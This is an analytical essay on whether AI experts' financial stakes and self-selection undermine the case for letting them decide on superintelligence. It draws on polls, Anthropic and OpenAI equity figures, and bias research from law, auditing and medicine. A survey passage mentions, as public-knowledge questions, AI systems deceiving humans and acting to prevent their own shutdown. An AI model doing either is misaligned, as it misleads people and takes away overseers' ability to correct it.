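# Conflicts of Interest and Self-Selection Among AI Experts, and the Case for Deferring to Them on Superintelligence

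## Why superintelligence decisions might be left to experts

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build one, and people disagree about whether anyone should, how soon, and who should decide. Some hold that AI experts should decide, since they understand the technology and most other people do not. A common objection is that these experts are not impartial. Many work for the companies that would build it, own shares in them, or depend on research funding from them or from donors who worry about AI risk. Others entered the field because of what they already believed about AI. The strength of this objection depends partly on evidence about money, careers and surveys, and partly on which decisions would be left to the experts.

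### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released a one-sentence petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the initial signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 133,000.

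The two conditions give scientists and the public separate vetoes. Even if every AI researcher agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would stand until the public wanted it built. The public's veto was deliberate. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained at the launch that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

The public's veto would matter in practice, at least in the United States. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll that the institute released with the Statement. About 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Opinion has not softened since. Mousicos's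 *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

People who work in AI seem to see the matter differently. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of respondents with jobs in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. However, these workers must be a small part of a general sample, and even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so many evidently said yes to both. Still, the result suggests that the decision could depend on who makes it.

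### The technocratic objection

Some critics of the Statement, like the policy analyst Dean Ball, mainly objected to its demand for proof of safety and doubted that existing research could proceed under it. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* objected to the public's veto, asking whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met such a standard.

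The technocratic objection is a more careful version of this complaint. On this view, whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely is a technical question that the public knows too little to answer. A wrong answer would do too much harm for the question to be left to people who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. Scientific consensus should therefore be enough, and public approval should not be required.

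Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2023) that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." He wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves on limits, and feared that government rules would be too restrictive. His position had changed, or at least softened, by the end of 2024, when Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions".

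The evidence that the public is poorly informed about AI is fairly good. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults and found that only 28% knew that a chatbot produces its answers by guessing which words should come next. Another 45% thought that it looks the answer up in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so practice does not seem to correct the misunderstanding. A voter probably does not need to know how a chatbot picks words to have a sensible view about superintelligence, but the Bryson Gillette survey tested some facts that are more relevant to the decision. Just under half of adults could correctly judge whether present AI systems can deceive humans, and even fewer could correctly judge whether these systems can act to prevent their own shutdown.

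The better-informed respondents in that survey were more worried. Among those who scored high on knowledge of what AI can do, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of those who scored low. An objector therefore cannot easily attribute public opposition to ignorance that education would remove. The objector can still argue that a poorly informed public is an unreliable judge whichever way it leans, and would be just as unreliable if a good advertising campaign won it over.

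Opinion polls also tend to measure what people want but not what they would give up to get it. *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (Axios, 2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which people wanted stronger oversight of AI but were ambivalent about how far regulation should go. Similarly, a commenter on freedomandutility's forum post *Technocracy vs populism* (2021) recalled a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. A decision about superintelligence is mostly about trade-offs, since delay would also put off whatever cures and discoveries the technology might bring.

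The part about costly errors is most fully developed in a work of political philosophy that does not mention AI. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) defended the competence principle, which holds that people who make a high-stakes decision and impose it on others by force must be competent and must decide competently. He argued that subjecting citizens to the choices of incompetent voters is wrong in the same way as forcing a patient to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon. He was arguing for limits on the right to vote, a conclusion that few people accept. The principle is more persuasive when applied to a single decision that could affect everyone alive and that nobody may be able to reverse.

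In a passage that Econlib (2011) reproduced, Brennan argued that ignorance or incompetence about politics can be a reason to deny people authority over others, but did not claim that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. On this view, an objector also avoids the awkward task of explaining what entitles AI researchers to decide for humanity, because it is enough that the public is not competent to do so.

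Democracies routinely delegate decisions to central banks, regulatory agencies and constitutional courts, as Rost points out, and they can do so safely because the legislature can monitor these specialists and take the power back. The American public also seems to favour leaving decisions about superintelligence to specialists. When the Bryson Gillette survey asked adults who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Many people who reject a race to superintelligence seem willing to let some experts decide, but the experts who build it would not be their first choice.

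All this makes the objection stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. But Brennan's competence principle requires decision-makers to be morally reasonable as well as competent. He drew on the example of juries, from which American courts remove people for bias as well as for incompetence. Anyone who uses this principle to exclude the public should also explain whether the experts would meet both requirements.

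### Believing experts and letting them decide

Suppose a town council is considering building a bridge. It asks a structural engineer how much weight the design can carry, and the engineer says forty tonnes. The councillors cannot do the calculation themselves, so they accept the answer. This is epistemic deference, which means believing something because an expert says so. If the council also lets the engineer decide whether to build the bridge, that is technocratic deference. The decision involves questions that a load calculation does not answer, such as what else the town could do with the money, whose houses would have to be demolished, and whether the people on the far bank want the traffic.

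In Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund called the move from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replied to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The distinction is useful whether or not democratic theory can support his reply, because deferring to experts about what is true and letting them decide what to do need different defences.

For superintelligence, the counterpart of the load calculation is a question like "how likely is it that the developers would lose control of the system?" The counterpart of the decision to build is "what chance of that is worth taking, and for whose benefit?" The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) makes much the same distinction, but concedes that nobody can separate the two completely. For example, a researcher who calls a system "safe"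 is both estimating the danger and judging how much danger is tolerable, usually without distinguishing the two.

The Statement's safety condition requires the public only to believe scientists, while the technocratic objection would also have the public let them decide. Lazar and Pascal (2023) take the opposite view in *AGI and Democracy*, arguing that even the choice to pursue human-level AI belongs to the public and that a few people at very few companies are now making it.

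An expert's bias does harm in both cases, but the harm differs. If the engineer owns the firm that would build the bridge, the council can ask another engineer to redo the calculations, or test the finished bridge with loaded lorries. It can't check the engineer's opinion that the town needs a bridge in either of these ways.

### Who counts as an AI expert

Here, "AI expert" means someone with technical competence in building or studying AI systems. The term does not imply skill at forecasting or at weighing risks to society against benefits. A person may know exactly how to train a large model and be no better than a well-read outsider at predicting what the world will look like ten years after its release.

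Most of the evidence concerns four groups. Company staff work for AI developers, especially frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Academics do AI research at universities. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Professional forecasters estimate the probability of future events and track how often they are right. Few of them are AI experts, and they are useful mainly as a comparison because they have practice at prediction and less at stake in this question.

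These groups overlap. Max Tegmark does AI research as a professor at MIT and is also president of the institute that launched the Statement. A researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team is a company employee and, on most readings, also a safety researcher. A survey that groups people by employer will therefore give different results from one that groups them by what they study.

### The argument in outline

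The reply that experts are not impartial is usually made in a sentence. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Many AI experts have conflicts of interest, or entered the field because of opinions they already held.
2. This distorts their judgments of risk.
3. Listeners cannot correct for the distortion well enough.
4. No undistorted experts are available to take their place.
5. So society should not leave the decision about superintelligence to experts.

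The opening premise is about people's circumstances, namely conflicts of interest and self-selection. A conflict of interest exists when something like money tends to make a person's judgment less reliable, whether or not it does so in the case at hand. Self-selection can occur without a financial motive. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes the people at the frontier of AI as a small and very homogeneous group who think alike. It quotes Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to make nearly everyone unemployable, and who says of the people this will anger, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

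Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the circumstances have actually changed the opinions. Someone can hold a fortune in AI shares and still judge the risk correctly, and a field may be full of worried people because there is something to worry about. Premise 3 matters because a known distortion can be harmless. A buyer who knows that a seller always overstates the value by a tenth can correct for it. Without Premise 4, the argument would show only that society should choose different experts.

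The four premises do not establish the conclusion on their own, because biased experts might still decide better than an ill-informed public. The argument also needs to compare the two. As a rule of thumb, the 2021 forum post suggests giving more weight to public opinion when uncertainty is high, because it brings in a wider range of moral views, and to experts when the options differ greatly in how much good or harm they could do. The post acknowledges that this rule doesn't help with threats to human survival, where both conditions hold.

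Premise 2 also leaves open which way the distortion runs. Some critics suspect that people who profit from AI play down the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, remembers hearing colleagues there say that they had to sell the public on human-level AI or it would not let them build it. This is one critic's recollection, from the discussion that Mowshowitz collected, but the motive is plausible. Other critics suspect the reverse. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it, which makes their products sound powerful and their own position indispensable. A safety researcher funded by a donor who is afraid of AI also has a reason to find it frightening. Listeners should worry more than experts who understate the danger and less than experts who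 overstate it, so a listener who cannot tell which group is doing which does not know whether to adjust up or down.

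## What a conflict of interest is and what AI experts stand to gain

In the main literature on conflicts of interest, saying that AI researchers have one is closer to describing their circumstances than to accusing them, and it leaves open whether they have said anything wrong. Most of this literature is about medicine, where drug companies have paid doctors and scientists for decades.

### Primary and secondary interests

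The most influential definition comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be fame or a favour to a friend. Thompson saw nothing wrong with most secondary interests in themselves. A surgeon has to earn a living, for example, and the fee is a problem only if it affects the decision to operate.

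In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, adopted nearly the same definition in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. It defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if she prescribes well. The institute also followed Thompson in treating a conflict as more severe when the secondary interest is large, when the professional has a lot of discretion, and when a mistake would do great harm. A researcher who estimates the chance of losing control of a superintelligence has far more discretion than an engineer who calculates the load on a bridge, because there is no agreed method for calculating that chance.

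In the opening chapter of *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001), the philosopher Michael Davis says that a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on that person's judgment and the person has a special interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable than usual. Davis compares such an interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge. The gauge may still give the right reading, but a careful person would not rely on it until someone had cleaned it.

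This definition is stricter than it looks, because somebody has to be relying on the judgment. A patient relies on a doctor, but it is less clear that the public relies on an engineer at an AI company who posts an opinion about human extinction. If the engineer is arguing the company's case, he or she is more like a lawyer, and people don't think a lawyer has a conflict of interest just because the client pays. That changes once the engineer advises a legislature or joins the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. It would change most under technocratic deference, because society would entrust the whole decision to such people. Someone who proposes this cannot reply that company staff never claimed to be neutral, because the proposal depends on their neutrality.

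Anthropic seems to accept in its own governance that money tends to affect judgments about safety. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public.

### Bias, corruption and strong opinions

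A bias is a systematic error of judgment in one direction, and someone can have either a bias or a conflict of interest without the other. An academic with no money at stake, for example, may overestimate the risk from AI out of pessimism. Davis thought that a known bias was in one way easier to deal with than a conflict of interest, because a listener can correct for it. With a conflict of interest, the listener knows only that something may be influencing the expert's judgment, and perhaps not how much.

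A researcher can acquire a conflict of interest just by accepting an ordinary pay package. Corruption requires more, such as an official agreeing to decide in someone's favour in return for a bribe. Most AI experts with conflicts of interest have therefore done nothing dishonest, and they can truthfully deny that anyone has bought their opinions while still having a conflict.

People also allege conflicts of interest as a way of expressing disagreement. Thompson's approach offers some protection against this. He argued that it is safer to go by visible circumstances, because outsiders can seldom see a person's motives. A listener should therefore be able to identify the conflict before hearing the opinion. An OpenAI shareholder who has a conflict of interest when calling superintelligence safe also has one when calling it dangerous.

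Intellectual commitment is harder to separate from an expert's judgment. A researcher who has argued for twenty years that nobody will be able to control advanced AI will probably be slow to notice evidence against this. But that belief is an opinion on the question the listener is asking, and a secondary interest has to be an interest in something else. If every firm opinion counted as a conflict of interest, only people who had never reached a conclusion would be free of conflicts, and they are seldom worth asking.

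### Reputation, a life's work and belonging to a movement

Researchers disagree about whether non-financial interests count as conflicts of interest. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that conflict-of-interest policies should not treat personal beliefs and experiences like financial interests. Everyone has beliefs and a background, and can't give them up the way they could sell shares. In Bero and Grundy's view, treating these as conflicts would exclude people with relevant experience and distract attention from corporate money, whose effects on research are well documented. They preferred to handle such interests through openness and a wider mix of people.

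Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth disagreed in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018). They argued that non-financial interests can also distort judgment and do serious harm, and that leaving them out gives a false picture of who is impartial. Thompson had earlier given a more practical reason for concentrating on money: it is easier to measure and regulate. That is a good reason to write rules about money first, but it does not show that a wish for fame distorts judgment any less.

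For AI, a non-financial interest should probably count when the person would lose something identifiable, beyond the embarrassment of having been wrong, if others accepted a particular answer. A safety researcher whose friends and job all come from a movement organised around AI risk would lose a good deal by concluding that the risk is negligible, and so would an engineer who has spent fifteen years on neural networks by concluding that the work should stop. Merely believing that AI is or isn't dangerous would not count. This rule still covers a great many experts, and listeners can rarely find out how much an expert's friendships depend on holding a particular opinion.

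The two kinds of interest can also pull the same person in opposite directions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Some prominent figures in the safety community have since turned against the company. An early employee's fortune may therefore depend on company growth that old friends consider reckless.

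### Shares in Anthropic

The largest stakes for which good figures exist are at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and its existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the first public trade was at $111.50 and that the price had fallen to $81.91 by November 24. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that it was about $120 by December 3.

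Another reason estimates of the company's total value differ is presumably that the higher ones include shares it has yet to issue, for example to staff who hold options. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the market debut. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites 13.4 billion existing shares from the prospectus, which at $83 each are worth about $1.1 trillion.

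Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, but a typical employee probably has much less, because early staff presumably hold far more than recent hires. The total looks plausible. On the first day of trading, the company let current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors sell a tenth of their locked-up shares, which MarketWatch puts at up to 315 million shares. Their whole holding would then be about 3.15 billion shares, worth roughly $260 billion at the offering price.

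The remaining shares are subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a public offering. Employees can sell another 35% once Anthropic has published its 2026 results, Novaknown reports, while the founders can sell 29% of theirs about 180 days after the debut, which would be in mid-May 2027. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring. An employee who wanted to end the conflict of interest today could do so only by renouncing the shares.

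The seven founders have the most at stake. According to Novaknown, each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. The company's figure for shares sold by existing holders is exactly seven times that share count. Each founder kept about 237 million shares, which is consistent with the roughly 240 million each that Lichtenberg (2026) took from the October filing in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At $120 a share, each founder's remaining stake is worth about $28 billion.

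The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Press estimates of the pledge vary widely because its value depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last price that private investors had paid. The Associated Press put the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price, and at $120 a share it would be about $160 billion. The company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable (a phrase also noted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so apparently nobody could force the founders to keep it.

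Some people with influence over safety don't have to be as disinterested as the trustees. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, bought 60,240 shares at the offering price, for about $5 million.

### OpenAI, other companies and the universities

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. It filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed its plans, NPR reported. OpenAI's current ownership structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has probably changed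 these percentages.

Altman took no shares in that restructuring, so someone can run a frontier company without the most obvious conflict of interest. Most OpenAI staff do have this conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Staff can sell their shares only when the company arranges it. In one such sale in October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

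Researchers at Google DeepMind receive shares in Alphabet, whose price depends on advertising and many other things besides AI, so their stake in any one decision about AI is usually more diluted than an Anthropic employee's. They also have an indirect interest in Anthropic, a competitor, because Google was one of seven companies that together bought about $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. Even an academic who avoids technology shares may own a little of Anthropic through a pension because, according to Novaknown, funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy it at the end of November.

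Such a tiny holding hardly matters, and regulators usually set a threshold. Under a rule the US Public Health Service adopted in 2011, medical researchers it funds must tell their university about a related stake in a listed company if the shares and any recent payments from that company total more than $5,000. At $120 a share, 42 Anthropic shares would exceed that threshold.

Some academics also have financial ties to the AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google for ten years while keeping a post at the University of Toronto, and Yann LeCun combined a professorship at New York University with a senior job at Meta. Other academics consult for AI companies, which can pay consultants in shares. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, include consultants. A newspaper that describes such a person only as "a professor" leaves out a financial interest that its readers need to know about.

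Salaries create a simpler interest in keeping the job. Shares strengthen that interest, because companies usually hand them over in instalments over several years, and employees who leave forfeit those they haven't yet received. An employee who angers the company can therefore lose a large sum even if the share price doesn't change.

### What a safety delay could cost an employee

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds 50,000 shares, about a tenth of the average that NPR's estimate implies. At $120 each, the shares are worth $6 million. If the company delays a model for safety reasons and the share price falls by 10%, to $108, the employee loses $600,000 before tax, or a year and a half's pay at a salary of $400,000.

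| Holding | Value at $120 a share | Loss if the price falls 10% | Loss if the price falls 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employee with 50,000 shares | $6 million | $600,000 | $3 million |
| Founder with 237 million shares | $28.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $14.2 billion |
| The 20% of that stake left after the pledge | $5.7 billion | $570 million | $2.8 billion |

Options make the loss proportionally larger. An option to buy a share at $60 yields a gain of $60 when the share trades at $120, but only $48 when it trades at $108, so a 10% fall in the share price cuts the gain by 20%.

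These losses are on paper, and the employee loses nothing from the delay if the price recovers before the lock-up ends. One employee's opinion is also unlikely to decide whether the delay happens. If speaking up for a delay made it one percentage point more likely, the expected cost to the employee would be 1% of $600,000, or $6,000. A founder has far more money at stake and far more influence, so the expected cost would be much larger. This calculation may understate how much the money sways ordinary staff, though, since people can find a conclusion unwelcome without working out whether their own opinion will affect the outcome.

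The assumption that the price would fall may also be wrong. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, expected investors to react when a company puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Yet when the company announced on November 30 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and ended the day up 15.86%, against 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

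The episode shows that an employee cannot safely assume that a short delay will cost money, but not that investors reward caution. The shares had already risen sharply on the previous trading day. The index funds had to buy on November 30, and rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Part of the news was also old, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

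A prohibition on superintelligence could hurt shareholders more. Even at its low point in late November, Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the past year, by Novaknown's estimate. Investors pay that much only if they expect a lot of growth, and a ban could rule out much of it. No government has tried such a ban, so the 50% column in the table is a guess, but it probably reflects what shareholders would fear from a ban better than the 10% column does.

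### Hard cases

A founder who has pledged shares to charity still has a secondary interest that puts pressure on their judgment, though the pledge makes the motive more admirable. The pledge is revocable, and the fifth that the founder would keep is still worth $5.7 billion. A person can hardly spend more on themselves with $28 billion than with $5.7 billion, so the last $20 billion may have mattered little to the founder as private wealth, but as a charitable fund it could pay for a great many vaccines. On the table's figures, a 10% fall in the shares' value would take about $2.3 billion from what one founder could give away, and a founder who takes the pledge seriously may care about that more than about any personal loss. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity with further shares, so staff who give are in a similar position on a smaller scale, as are charities that hope for the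 money.

Former employees often seem more independent than they are. Their salary ends when they resign, but they keep the shares they earned, which may make up most of what they own. Former Anthropic staff were among those who could sell only a tenth of their locked-up shares on the first day. A company can also threaten to take shares away. Until May 2024, OpenAI warned departing staff in their exit papers that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. A former employee who has sold all their shares is much more independent, so anyone deciding how far to rely on a former insider should ask whether they still hold shares before asking why they left.

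LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that fears of AI taking over are exaggerated. Both opinions now suit his company, which sells an alternative to language models and would suffer from strict limits on advanced AI. But he set out the technical programme in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, so the company cannot have caused his opinion of language models. He probably founded the company because of that opinion. He still has a conflict of interest, because the definition is about how reliable his judgment is now, and he would lose a lot of money if he changed his mind.

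A researcher who owns no shares but would lose their job under a ban also has a conflict of interest, though usually a smaller one. They stand to lose the difference between their current salary and whatever their next job would pay, and someone who can train large models can probably find other work. Many safety researchers might keep their jobs, since meeting the Statement's safety condition would require safety research. For someone who has spent a career trying to build human-level AI, being told to stop may matter more than the lost salary.

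If that counts, nearly everyone who knows how to build frontier systems has some conflict of interest. Davis's requirement of a special interest partly answers the objection that a definition covering a whole profession is useless. Everyone has an interest in surviving, so that interest does not set AI researchers apart from the people who would rely on them. Unlike most people, however, the researchers would lose their livelihood if work on superintelligence stopped, and they differ enormously in how much else they would lose.

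## How financial stakes have affected expert judgment in other fields

AI researchers' conflicts of interest would matter little if such conflicts seldom changed what people believe. There is little direct evidence about AI researchers, but scholars have studied the question in law, accounting and medicine for decades. They usually find that conflicts of interest affect judgment, though often by less than critics of industry assume.

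### The same evidence read from two sides

Scientists at drug companies and scientists at universities may have disagreed before anyone paid them, so comparing the two groups cannot easily show how the money affected their judgment. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

The best-known experiments of this kind use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students play the two parties in pairs. Both players read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had read them too. Each then guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned money or course points for a close guess. In the 26 pairs that got no further help, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $22,000 higher than the drivers'. The judge had awarded $30,560.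 About a third of these pairs failed to settle, although every round of haggling cost both players legal fees.

An earlier version of the experiment showed when the distortion happens by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses (Autor, 2006, lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer reported in 1995 that 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles from the start, against 6% when they learned them later. Everyone knew their side by the time the bargaining began, so the distortion must have started while they were reading.

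The size of this effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role again made settlement less likely, but by much less than before. They counted the replication as a success, although one of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They attributed that result to the effect's small size.

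Trained professionals, like students, can favor the side they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five made-up cases that accounting rules left open. Half the auditors imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

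Eight percentage points is a modest gap, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the auditors were also under very little pressure to favour the company. Nobody paid them to do so, and they never met a client or had to justify an answer. They also had reason to be careful, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a court convicted it of obstructing justice.

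### Why the distortion can be sincere

To test whether people only pretend to believe what suits their side, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 112 volunteers played buyers, sellers or their agents in the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors. The panel's value was $14 million, but the sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Any agent who had been exaggerating for a client now had good reason to stop, so most agents probably believed their own figures.

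The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts account for about an eighth of the gap. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

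A likely explanation is that people's roles change which evidence they look for. Someone advising a seller looks for reasons why the company is valuable. When later asked for an honest estimate, the adviser remembers more reasons for a high price than for a low one. A bonus for accuracy encourages the adviser to sum up these reasons honestly, but doesn't supply the ones the adviser failed to look for earlier.

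If this is right, telling people to be objective should do little, and making them look at the other side's evidence should help. Babcock and colleagues found both. Warning participants about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased but apparently thought they were immune themselves. But when the experimenters asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and 96% of pairs settled. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but still leaned towards the side they had been given.

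*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their realising it. An AI researcher who says that owning shares has not affected their opinion of the risks may be honest, but the statement is weak evidence that the opinion is sound.

How the agents were paid made no measurable difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. All three groups were biased towards their clients. This suggests that an AI company employee who sold every share might keep much of the bias, because they would still be working for the company's success. The experiment is weak evidence about large fortunes, though, because the sums were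 only a few dollars. With 56 agents divided among six conditions, it could also easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

### Sponsored research in medicine

Experiments last about an hour, so they cannot show how financial stakes affect judgment over a career. The best data on that come from drug trials, because trials often measure similar things and their reports usually name the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared trials by funder. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

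Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to show a difference either way. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

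A sponsor can influence a result without anyone falsifying data. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, says this can happen through the choice of question, the study's design and conduct, the analysis, selective reporting of good results, and "spin" in the conclusions. The amount of company involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone, compared with 80% of those it funded jointly.

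Some reviews find no clear link between funding and results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found that sponsored trials had better results and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Of the industry-funded trials, 32 of 40 (80%) had positive conclusions, against 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio of these rates is almost exactly that in the Cochrane review, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish such a difference from chance, so the lack of a significant link is weak evidence that funding has no effect.

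The gap was far larger in research on tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful (94%), while only 10 of the other 75 did (13%). Once Barnes and Bero accounted for these ties, an article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not explain its conclusion.

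The study resembles the motorcycle case in that all these authors were reviewing much the same literature, but nobody assigned them to sides at random. The industry chose whom to pay, and it did not choose neutrally. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts that the industry's research council, where lawyers often made the funding decisions, refused proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous. The 94% therefore mostly shows how well an industry can find and support scientists who agree with it, rather than how a grant affects a scientist with an open mind.

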